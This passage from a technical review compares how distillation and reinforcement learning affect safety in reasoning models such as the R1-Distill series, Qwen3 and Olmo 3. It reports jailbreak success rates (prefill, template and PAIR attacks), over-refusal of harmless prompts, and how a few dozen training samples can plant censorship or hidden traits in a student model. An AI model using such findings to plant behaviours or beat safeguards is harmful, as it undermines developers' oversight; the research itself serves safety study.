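| Llama 8B | 87.0% | 35.6% | 17.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 87.0% | 23.6% | 19.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 81.0% | 18.8% | 21.7 | 62.2 |

At 7B, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 80 points, though Zhang and colleagues describe the rise as slight. The training set contained only prompts that the model should refuse, so it gave the students no examples of when to comply. The three larger students still mostly learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the two smaller ones became worse at it.

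Size alone is unlikely to explain the break between the 7B and 8B students. They have almost the same number of parameters, yet after retraining the 7B model refused harmless prompts two and a half times as often as the 8B. The 7B and 1.5B students started from maths-specialised models, while the other three started from general ones. Retraining on the same 15,000 responses removed the trend with size on plain requests but created one in the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This new trend may reflect pretraining rather than size.

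The retraining also reduced reasoning ability slightly more than the overall averages suggest, because those averages include TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which every student improved. The average of the other four tests, which cover maths, science and coding, fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points at four sizes and rose by 1.2 points at 14B.

### One set of traces, several sizes

If imitation makes student models more alike, as the theory predicts, training models of different sizes on the same responses should bring their safety closer together. Some of the best evidence on this comes from SafeChain, a dataset of about 40,000 reasoning responses selected for safety and meant to make models safer. Jiang and colleagues published the dataset, which is named after their paper, and several later teams used it as a baseline.

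Fu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of three Qwen3 models and two of the students on SafeChain. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful response before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | StrongREJECT before | StrongREJECT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 56.6% | 61.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.0% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
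| Qwen3 8B | 35.7% | 49.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 88.2% | 62.7% | 80.3% | 47.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70.8% | 52.6% | 43.7% | 20.3% |

After retraining, the HarmBench gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models shrank from 47.5 points to 7.5. The small models became safer and the large one less safe, as the theory predicts when the safety of the training text falls between theirs. Someone who looked only at the retrained models would conclude that size hardly affected safety in the Qwen3 family.

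Other teams saw the same damage to the larger model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed, the gap between the highest and lowest HarmBench scores across four Qwen3 sizes shrank from 33 points to 17. On StrongREJECT, the harmful-response rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 4% to 39%. Jia and colleagues found that SafeChain lowered the same model's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. One possible explanation is that the responses, though selected for safety, include many cautious answers to borderline requests, which teach a model to engage where it used to refuse. The model that wrote them was also not especially cautious. Fu and colleagues identify it as the 70B student, and Lee and colleagues as R1 itself.

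However, a shared training set has a levelling effect only if the students can learn the teacher's behaviour from it. Lee and colleagues also tried STAR-1, a set of 1,000 responses that Wang and colleagues obtained from R1 and filtered strictly. Lee and colleagues summarise safety as the average of three harmful-response rates and the rate of refusing harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better. STAR-1 lowered this average from 50.2% to 47.7% in the 1.5B student and from 39.1% to 13.6% in the 8B student, so the gap between them tripled. Probably 1,000 examples were too few for the smallest model to learn from with LoRA.

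This qualifies the prediction for DeepSeek's original distillation. Its 800,000 samples included plenty of reasoning, but possibly almost no examples of handling harmful requests. The students should therefore differ much less in mathematical style than in safety, which fits the wide range of StrongREJECT scores across sizes. The range would probably have been narrower if the samples had included many harmful requests.

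### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning for safety

Of the studies that measure safety, the one by Jia and colleagues comes closest to changing only the training method. They either fine-tuned the 7B student on the STAR-1 responses or trained it with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using a separate reward model to score each chain of thought and answer. They also fine-tuned it on two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1. AIR-Bench is scored here as a refusal rate.

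| Training of the 7B student | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| Fine-tuning on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best results on both safety tests, and again on Qwen3-8B. But its advantage over the best fine-tuning was small compared with the differences among datasets. On AttaQ, switching from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on the same prompts added 0.02, while switching datasets under the same method made a difference of up to 0.39. A researcher who compared reinforcement learning only with SafeChain fine-tuning would have credited the method with a large benefit that came mostly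 from the data.

Even the comparison on STAR-1 prompts varies more than the training method, because only the reinforcement-trained model was trained on the reward model's standard of a good response. Neither safety test measures over-refusal, so the reinforcement-trained model, which refused more often on AIR-Bench, could also be more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The students may also be unusually responsive to safety text written by R1. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the 7B student's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview by only 0.02. Granite started out safer and so had less room to improve, but this does not fully explain the gap, because the retrained student overtook it. Jia and colleagues found that the student already gave STAR-1 text a higher probability than Granite did, as one would expect, because the student was also trained on R1's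 text. A safety method that works well on the students because it uses R1's writing may therefore work less well on a model that developed its own style of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

The two methods also affected the model's reasoning differently. Jia and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "hmm". On harmful prompts, this uncertainty fell from 0.24 in the original student to 0.12 after fine-tuning and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after fine-tuning but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model more decisive about harmful requests while leaving it freer to explore different approaches to a hard problem.

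Lee and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking on a much smaller model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using a safety classifier as the main source of reward, and compared it with their own method, ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe gives the model an instruction to refuse along with each harmful prompt, discards the responses that a classifier judges unsafe, and fine-tunes the model on the rest without the instruction. The safety average fell from 48.2% to 37.0% after GRPO and to 29.7% after ThinkSafe, which took about a seventh of the time. GRPO did slightly better on reasoning, at 45.7% against 44.0%.

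The two studies differ in model size, reward source and fine-tuning text, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Together they give no reason to assume that either reinforcement learning or imitation produces a safer model than the other.

### Text from the model itself and text from elsewhere

ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on fixed responses that the model wrote itself, so it separates the effect of the text's source from that of the training algorithm. It lowered the students' safety average by 8 points at 1.5B, 14 at 7B and 20 at 8B. Lee and colleagues caution that the method relies on safety knowledge left over from earlier training, which a model built from a base model may lack. All three students were built from base models, and the smallest may have had the least of this knowledge.

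The 7B and 8B students also needed training data that included the reasoning behind refusals. When the team removed the chain of thought from the refusals, the retrained 7B student's safety average, where higher is worse, rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, about where it had been before any safety training. The 8B student's average rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the reasoning improved the average slightly. The contents of DeepSeek's general data are unknown, but if they included refusals without reasoning, those refusals may have done little to make the students safer.

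Training on a safer teacher's responses can still improve a model's safety more than training on its own. When Lee and colleagues trained the 1.5B student on responses from Qwen3-1.7B, its safety average (lower is safer) fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points when they used its own responses. But both models got worse at reasoning when trained on each other's responses. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, even though the two models are nearly the same size.

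The on-policy safety training described in the previous section uses responses that the model generates as it trains, instead of a fixed set. Fu and colleagues compared this method with ThinkSafe on the same prompts. Their safety score runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both harmful responses and over-refusal. The last column of the table shows how much of the remaining gap to 100 the on-policy method closed.

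| Model | Fixed responses | On-policy | Gain | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 82.7 | 88.2 | 5.5 | 32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 89.9 | 92.9 | 3.1 | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1 | 96.4 | 0.3 | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 69.2 | 78.1 | 8.9 | 29% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 93.1 | 2.3 | 25% |

The smallest models gained the most points, but they also had the most left to gain. As a share of the remaining shortfall, the improvement was similar in four of the five models, including both students. Whether the effect of on-policy training varies with model size therefore depends partly on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the shortfall, and the same would be true of *G*.

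The two methods also differed in more than the source of their training text. The on-policy method trained the model to match the prompted copy's probabilities for every possible next token, while ThinkSafe trained on single sampled tokens. Fu and colleagues also chose their safety instruction from 30 candidates by how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. Among three candidates that did so between 9% and 78% of the time, the more effective instructions led to safer models after training, so part of the measured advantage may come from the better instruction.

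Jailbreak tests gave mixed results for the students. When an attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the on-policy method reduced the success rate from 14.3% to 3.6% at 1.5B and from 8.2% to 0.4% at 8B. Against jailbreak templates written by people, it did worse than ThinkSafe at both sizes, and the success rate at 8B rose from 10.8% to 20.9%. The PAIR attack succeeded less often against it at 1.5B and slightly more often at 8B. A method's advantage on plain requests can disappear or reverse under attack, as the effect of size did in the earlier tests.

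### What safety training reveals about forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argued that on-policy training forgets less because it keeps a model close to its starting point. The safety experiments mostly support this, although they test specifically for lost reasoning ability. In Jia and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning on R2D-R1 lowered the AIME score from 74.2% to 60.1% and fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered it to 67.6%, while reinforcement learning left it at 75.2%. But fine-tuning on STAR-1 also preserved the score, at 74.7%, and slightly outscored reinforcement learning on the science questions. Supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen text can evidently avoid most of the forgetting that people associate with the method.

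Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own ThinkSafe responses and 7.35 on STAR-1. Yet training on STAR-1 didn't harm the model's reasoning. Its average reasoning score was 64.9% before training, 65.0% after STAR-1 and 64.4% after ThinkSafe. Perplexity alone therefore doesn't reliably predict forgetting. The amount of training must also matter, and STAR-1 contains only 1,000 examples.

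DeepSeek trained its distilled models on another model's text for a very large number of updates, so substantial forgetting is plausible. Of the six students, only the 70B model had been trained to refuse before distillation, so only it could forget trained refusals. The experiments on safety training reverse the order by teaching reasoning models to refuse, and the amount of forgetting may differ between the two orders. Refusal seems to depend on the first few tokens of a response, so it may be easier to lose and to restore than mathematical skill.

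### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments uses both methods to train starting models of several sizes for reasoning and then measures safety. DeepSeek used both methods on one 32B base model to compare reasoning. Kim and colleagues used models of two sizes but tested only mathematics. The studies by Zhang, Lee and Fu and their colleagues cover several sizes and measure safety, but they vary the safety training of models that could already reason. These studies show how easily the level of safety can change, but they don't measure *R*.

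Half of a small version of the experiment already exists. The 14B and 32B students, which anyone can download, were trained from general Qwen2.5 base models. The comparison also needs versions of the same two base models trained with reasoning RL. DeepSeek has already done the more expensive of these two runs, which produced Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. With the 14B run done as well, a researcher could test all four models on the same prompts and compare the gap between the distilled and reinforcement-trained models at 14B with the gap at 32B.

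## What the students inherit from their shared teacher

All six R1-Distill students learned from the same body of text, so they may share habits unrelated to their size. If they do, a researcher who tests all six is partly measuring the same habits six times. The most direct evidence of a shared habit comes from a study of how two of the students arrive at a refusal.

### How the chain of thought affects refusal

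Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open reasoning models. Two were the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was also distilled, but from a much larger Qwen3 model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning. The main prompt set contained 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five benchmarks. The team added 500 borderline requests for the first analysis because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set.

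Each model wrote five chains of thought for each prompt and then five final answers from each chain, which gives up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge that saw only the final answer scored it as

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A score of 0 is a refusal and a score of 1 is full compliance. (The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models under test, though on 200 sample answers its scores were close to those of GPT-4o-mini.)

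If a model settles on refusal before it starts reasoning, answers that follow the same reasoning chain should vary as much as answers that follow different chains. They should vary less if the chain affects the answer. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores within a single chain and across different chains.

| Model | Mean score | Spread across all answers to a prompt | Spread among answers from one chain |
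|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B student | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Qwen 7B student | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread falls in every model, and Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought influences whether the model refuses. But part of the fall may come from the size of the groups. Suppose a model complies with a request one time in 25 and the chain has no influence. The spread among five answers would still average only about half the spread among 25, because most groups of five would contain no compliant answer. So the halving in the two students is weaker evidence of the chain's influence than it looks. The 93% fall in GPT-OSS-20B is far too large for group size to explain.

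The evidence for the students is stronger on individual prompts. The Llama student wrote five reasoning chains for one request for help with identity theft. Two of them led to full compliance in all ten further answers, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. This split would almost never happen if the chain had no effect on the answer.

### One opening sentence, two students

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the chain the outcome is settled by cutting chains off after the first sentence, the second and so on, and having the model finish each one ten times. They used only prompts where answers varied widely between chains and hardly at all within them, and set the thresholds so that each model had at least 32. In the Llama student, most of the variation disappeared early in the chain, often after a single sentence.

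They then took opening sentences from the Llama student's chains and had both students continue from each of them 15 times. Very similar openings led to opposite outcomes, but each opening usually led to the same outcome in both students. The paper gives results for 28 openings across six prompts. The Qwen student scored at most 0.33 on the 12 openings where the Llama student scored 0.11 or less, and at least 0.88 on the ten where the Llama student scored 0.77 or more. Across all 28, the two students' scores had a correlation of 0.95, although the Qwen student complied somewhat more overall, averaging 0.51 against 0.41.

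Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesize that both students inherited these associations from their teacher, but the wording of the openings could also explain them. Eleven of the 28 openings mention that a user, or someone else, is asking for something, and neither student scored above 0.15 on any of these. The other 17 mostly treat the task as the model's own, and on those the Llama student averaged 0.66 and the Qwen student 0.82. Any competent language model, whoever wrote its training text, might discuss whether to help after a sentence that describes a suspicious request from the outside, and continue with the task after a sentence that has already started on it.

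The obvious control is a model with a different teacher, such as Qwen3-8B, which was already in the study. The shared-teacher hypothesis would gain a good deal of support if the same openings had weaker or different effects on Qwen3-8B, but the shared teacher would explain little if the effects were the same. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the transfer test only for the Qwen 7B student. They also propose running it in the opposite direction and trying the openings on R1 itself.

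The high correlation also partly reflects how the team chose the prompts. They picked ones where the Llama student's answers went to extremes, and openings that score near 0 or 1 produce a higher correlation than openings in the middle would. The first sentence may matter very little on an ordinary prompt that a student nearly always refuses or nearly always answers.

Something still carries over between two students that started from different companies' base models. It is unclear whether it comes from their teacher, which was mostly the intermediate checkpoint that wrote the reasoning samples.

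### The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B behaved differently on its own set of high-variance prompts, with the variation in its answers declining gradually over the whole chain instead of collapsing at the start. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be one cause of the difference, because a student copies reasoning without discovering what it is for, so it might produce "the form of deliberation without its full function". If so, they add, findings from distilled models may not carry over to models trained in other ways.

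This is the closest anyone has come to observing the difference between *D* and *R* (the safety of distilled and of reinforcement-trained models at a given size) inside the reasoning. But the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B has more than twice as many parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI also gave it explicit safety training, called deliberative alignment, which first teaches a model to recall and reason about written safety rules and then rewards it for doing so. That training alone could produce slower, more deliberate refusals. A model that had learned to reason about safety rules only by imitation might show the same gradual pattern.

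The two models also faced different questions, because the team selected prompts separately for each. The three examples printed for the Llama student are requests for help with identity theft, panic-inducing fake news and a smear against a politician. Those printed for GPT-OSS-20B include a question about phrases that might unintentionally distress a vulnerable person and a request for a post arguing against surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B presumably refused the plainly harmful requests every time, so only its responses to borderline ones could vary. A borderline question may simply take longer to decide. Testing both models on prompts where both give varying responses would remove this problem, if there are enough such prompts.

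The team found that, in all four models, refusal was harder to separate from general ability in the models' internal activity than earlier work had found in non-reasoning chat models. This was also true of GPT-OSS-20B, so it can't be unique to R1's students.

### Political censorship

Political censorship is a better marker of inheritance than refusal of harmful requests, because Meta had no reason to teach it to a Llama model. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and that three models from OpenAI and Meta do not treat as harmful. R1 nearly always responded to them with an empty chain of thought and a stock statement favourable to the Chinese government. The six students appear to have inherited almost none of this behaviour. They responded this way, or refused, on only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts (15 to 30 responses each), while DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4%.

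Cyberey and Evans (2025) found far more in *Steering the CensorShip*, where they gave three of the Qwen students 1,455 prompts on topics sensitive in China and 513 ordinary harmful requests.

| Student | Harmful requests refused | Sensitive prompts refused | Chain of thought skipped on sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

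On harmful requests, these students skipped the chain of thought about 5% of the time at most.

The prompts explain some of the disagreement. Some of Cyberey and Evans's prompts are questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused. Others may be objectionable for ordinary reasons, since *R1dacted* reports that an OpenAI model also refused about 83% of one public collection of this type. Neither point explains the skipped reasoning, though, because R1 skipped it on all 10,030 prompts and the students almost never did. The prompt format may be responsible. DeepSeek advises users to begin the model's response with the marker that opens the chain of thought, followed by a line break, which makes the model less likely to leave the chain empty. Cyberey and Evans left out the line break. If the *R1dacted* experiments followed the advice, their results would understate how readily the students skip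 their reasoning.

The Qwen students are also a poor test of what came from DeepSeek, because Alibaba's base models may already have had some censorship before distillation. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models on 145 political questions and found much higher refusal rates among those developed in China.

The 70B student, which was fine-tuned from Meta's instruct model, is more informative. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, compared the two and found that the student refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that Meta's model discussed freely. Nearly all the student's refusals in their sample came with an empty chain of thought, as R1's do. The study searched for topics that the student refuses and did not estimate how often it refuses, so the result is compatible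 with the low rate in *R1dacted*. DeepSeek's fine-tuning text seems to be the only plausible source of this behaviour.

R1 and the students could both have learned the behavior from the 800,000 samples they were all fine-tuned on, so the finished R1 is not necessarily the source. DeepSeek-V3, which supplied much of the general data, is a plausible origin. It censors some of the same prompts, and any refusals among its samples that lack a chain of thought would teach the pattern that Rager and colleagues found.

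A student may learn to censor from only a few such samples. *R1dacted* added 30 censored responses about Taiwan to a distillation set of 1,000 reasoning problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores hardly changed. With ten samples it censored 82%, and with ten that all used one fixed refusal sentence it censored 98.5%. Some of the censorship also spread to other political topics. The same proportion of DeepSeek's set would be about 23,000 samples, and the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the proportion matters. It does show that a small part of the training text can determine what a student refuses with little effect on its reasoning scores.

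A student does not always inherit its teacher's censorship when the training text is about something else. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows*, the San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on output from DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested it on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one about something else. The teacher's censorship did not carry over. The company's post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* identifies the student as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the training topic as financial reasoning. This is one pair of models, tested by a company that sells distilled models, but it fits the other results, which suggest that censorship passes to a student mainly through examples of censorship.

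### Traits passed through unrelated data

A student may also pick up its teacher's traits from unrelated training data, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher told to love cats wrote number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the effect as reliable in several of OpenAI's models and also present in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If caution or recklessness can pass to a student this way, the R1-Distill students might have picked up their teacher's attitude to harmful requests from its maths solutions.

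Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a starting model, and they gave a mathematical argument for why sharing one should help. No R1-Distill student meets this condition, because the teacher was trained from DeepSeek's base model and the students from models made by Alibaba and Meta.

The condition now looks less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters, on numbers written by teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how many students came to favour that animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their initial random weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a typical gain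 of 0.8 points. Between two different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. All of these results were statistically significant, so a shared start is not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. (They also obtained the effect without LoRA, contrary to what the title of the other paper suggests.)

The shared starting point mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token. DeepSeek trained its students on text alone, the case where hidden transfer is weaker. Hidden transfer of a safety trait to these students is therefore possible but probably slight, and nobody has tested it with refusal or at these sizes.

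Tang and colleagues also found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop separately and differ from model to model. The 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. If students of different sizes absorb a shared teacher's habits to different degrees, a plot of safety against size could partly reflect those differences.

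### Six students, one teacher

Suppose a researcher wants to know how safe distilled reasoning models are in general, not just these six. Each result then depends on the teacher, on the individual student and on the prompts. Let *τ*² be the variance between teachers, *σ*² the variance between students of one teacher, and *ε*² the variance between responses. With *m* teachers, *k* students for each teacher and *n* separate prompts for each student, the variance of the overall average is

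*τ*²/*m* + *σ*²/(*mk*) + *ε*²/(*mkn*)

Adding prompts shrinks only the last term, adding students of the same teacher shrinks only the last two, and only adding teachers shrinks the first. The table uses invented standard deviations of 10 points between teachers, 6 between students and 50 between responses.

| Design | Teachers | Students per teacher | Prompts per student | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
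| A series like R1-Distill | 1 | 6 | 300 | 10.4 points |
| Ten times the prompts | 1 | 6 | 3,000 | 10.3 points |
| Twice as many sizes | 1 | 12 | 300 | 10.2 points |
| Three teachers | 3 | 2 | 300 | 6.4 points |
| Six teachers | 6 | 1 | 300 | 4.9 points |

The first and last designs both need six models and 1,800 responses, but the last has less than half the error.

A researcher with only one teacher can't estimate the error due to differences between teachers, because the usual variance estimate divides by the number of teachers minus one, which is zero. Published tests of the students base their margins of error on the number of prompts, so those margins are correct for claims about these six models but too narrow for claims about distilled models as a class.

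Claims about size are somewhat more reliable, because a teacher that makes every student equally safer leaves the trend unchanged, just as a constant gap between *D* and *R* does. But a teacher distorts the trend if its text helps large students more than small ones, or the reverse. Suppose the rise in safety from the smallest student to the largest varies between teachers with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 300 prompts for each of the two students, the standard error of the rise is 9.0 points. With 3,000 prompts it is 8.1, and more prompts cannot bring it below 8. Using four teachers, with 300 prompts per student, would reduce it to 4.5. On these invented figures, the 32.6-point rise that Wang and colleagues found between 1.5B and 32B would be well above the standard error even with one teacher, but their 3.9-point rise between 14B and 32B would be below it even with four.

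The real variation between teachers is unknown, but there are signs that it isn't negligible. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning one base model, OLMo-3-32B, on different teachers' responses and then asking it which AI it was. After training on responses from Claude Sonnet 4, it claimed to be Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on responses written by people. Training on responses from DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro transferred little of those models' identities. The result concerns identity rather than safety, but it shows that teachers can differ greatly in what they pass on to the same student.

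Strictly, a replication needs a new set of training text, not necessarily a new teacher. A single teacher can produce very different text depending on how researchers prompt it and filter its responses, as the gap between SafeChain and STAR-1 showed.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. If a developer applies one recipe at six sizes, with the same problems, reward and settings, the resulting models share whatever flaws the recipe has, even though they do not copy one another's sentences. A reward model that scores vague answers as safe would distort the training of all six. The same formula applies with "recipe" in place of "teacher", and adding OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model to the 20B one would only add a second size trained with the same recipe. A measured gap between *D* and *R* therefore applies only to one body of text and one recipe. The text is much easier to vary than the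 recipe. Fine-tuning the 14B and 32B starting models on a second teacher's responses would give a rough first idea of how much the trend with size depends on which teacher wrote the training text.

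## Model families trained with reinforcement learning at several sizes

Researchers could measure *R* directly, without using R1-Distill as a stand-in, if developers had released a well-documented family of models trained with reinforcement learning at every size. A few families nearly meet this description. Qwen3, the most obvious candidate, does not, because its small models are distilled too. Olmo 3 has reinforcement-trained models at two sizes, with published safety scores for both, but whether the larger one is safer depends on how long it was trained.

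### Which sizes went through reinforcement learning

According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models went through all four of Alibaba's post-training stages. Alibaba distilled the lightweight models from larger ones, which took about a tenth of the GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor). Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the 8B model learned from the 235B model and skipped every reinforcement learning stage. Replacing R1-Distill with the small Qwen3 models would therefore substitute one distilled series for another.

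OpenAI's GPT-OSS comes in two sizes, 20B and 120B, which Hariri and colleagues describe as reasoning models post-trained with reinforcement learning. The 20B model also had explicit safety training, so a comparison of the two sizes would measure the effects of reasoning RL and safety RL together. Distilled counterparts would also be hard to build, because they would have to start from the checkpoints that preceded this training, and OpenAI released only the finished models.

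The Allen Institute for AI documents its family much more fully in *Olmo 3* (2025). Olmo 3 Think has 7B and 32B versions, both trained in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning responses, largely written by R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two supplied responses. The third was reinforcement learning on maths, coding, instruction following and general chat.

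Two research projects skipped the imitation stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 maths problems each. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models on up to 129,000 maths and reasoning problems. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training Alibaba's vision-language family with distillation first and reinforcement learning last, the reverse of the order used for R1-Distill's teacher and students.

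| Family | Sizes with reinforcement learning | Starting point for it | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Flagships only, not the 8B | Fine-tuned reasoning model | General RL in the flagships |
| GPT-OSS | 20B, 120B | Fine-tuned model | Safety rules taught by imitation, then rewarded (20B) |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | Distilled model after DPO | Safety prompts in the first two stages |
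| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B, and five others | Base model | None |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Base model | None |
| Qwen3-VL | Last stage of the pipeline | Distilled model | General RL for human preferences |

SimpleRL-Zoo is useful here despite its maths-only training, because four of its ten starting models are the ones DeepSeek used for its distilled Qwen 7B, Llama 8B, Qwen 14B and Qwen 32B models. If researchers can get the SimpleRL-Zoo models, which Zeng and colleagues promised to release, they can compare distilled and reinforcement-trained versions of the 14B and 32B models without any new training. No published safety study has made that comparison. Hu and colleagues have released a second reinforcement-trained version of the 32B starting model.

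However, the paired models differ greatly in ability. Zeng and colleagues' 14B and 32B models scored 14.2% and 27.2% on the 2024 AIME, while the distilled models of those sizes scored around 70%. Comparing refusal rates would therefore be fairer than comparing harmfulness scores. Neither project evaluated safety. Their evaluations covered maths, science, general knowledge and, in SimpleRL-Zoo, instruction following.

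### Safety scores at 7B and 32B

*Olmo 3* reports one overall Safety score for each model, where higher is safer. The score is based on final answers with the chain of thought removed. The developers ran the same tests on other companies' models, including two of the R1-Distill students.

| Models | Training | 7B or 8B | 32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Distillation | 54.0 | 63.6 | +9.6 |
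| Olmo 3 Think, first stage | Distillation | 65.8 | 64.8 | −1.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think, second stage | Distillation, DPO | 67.7 | 65.3 | −2.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think, first release | Distillation, DPO, RL | 70.7 | 68.8 | −1.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think, with the longer-trained 32B | Distillation, DPO, RL | 70.7 | 83.6 | +12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | Distillation, then RL | 82.9 | 82.7 | −0.2 |

The distilled students become safer with size, while the first Olmo 3 release becomes very slightly less safe, though that decline may be noise. The developers measured how much scores vary when they repeat an evaluation, but they do not report this for Safety. If Safety scores vary as much as those on the noisiest benchmark they list, two averages of three runs could differ by about 2.4 points by chance.

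The first 32B release of Olmo 3 Think had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The developers continued the same run to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 14.8 points higher on Safety. *Olmo 3* describes most benchmarks outside maths, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged by the extra training, but its table shows that Safety rose more than every other benchmark except one instruction-following test. The developers stopped the run because they ran out of computing power, and performance was still improving.

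The 32B model looks no safer than the 7B model if its training stops at 750 steps, but much safer if it stops at 2,300. A claim about how safety varies with size under reinforcement learning therefore needs a rule for when to stop training each model.

It is unclear why Safety rose. The reinforcement learning data has no safety category, although some of its chat prompts came from collections of real conversations and may have included harmful requests. A language model scored the open-ended chat responses for quality and may have given polite refusals higher scores than harmful answers. Better instruction following might also have raised scores on some of the tests.

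Olmo 3 also allows a partial check on using distilled models in place of reinforcement-trained ones, because its first training stage produces a distilled model at each size. In the first release, the later stages added 4.9 points at 7B and 4.0 at 32B. This gap was nearly constant, so the distilled models gave the right trend with size. With the longer-trained 32B model, the gap at that size is 18.8 points and the distilled models give the wrong trend. Part of each gap comes from DPO, and the reinforcement learning started from a distilled model instead of a base model. The figures therefore estimate what further training adds to distillation, not what reinforcement learning would do without it.

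The near-equal scores after the first stage also support the theory that training models of different sizes on the same text evens out the differences between them. About 90,000 of the 2.3 million prompts in that stage (4%) concerned safety. DeepSeek's training set may have had few or no such prompts, and the R1-Distill scores are much further apart, although some of that gap could be because the students started from different types of model.

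Outside tests of the 7B model make the effect of the later stages look less certain. Latif and colleagues found that, from the first stage to the last, the share of unsafe answers fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier family without long reasoning, reports that the 32B model's Safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9 in the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This inconsistency is unsurprising when the reward has little to do with safety, since any change in safety is then a side effect.

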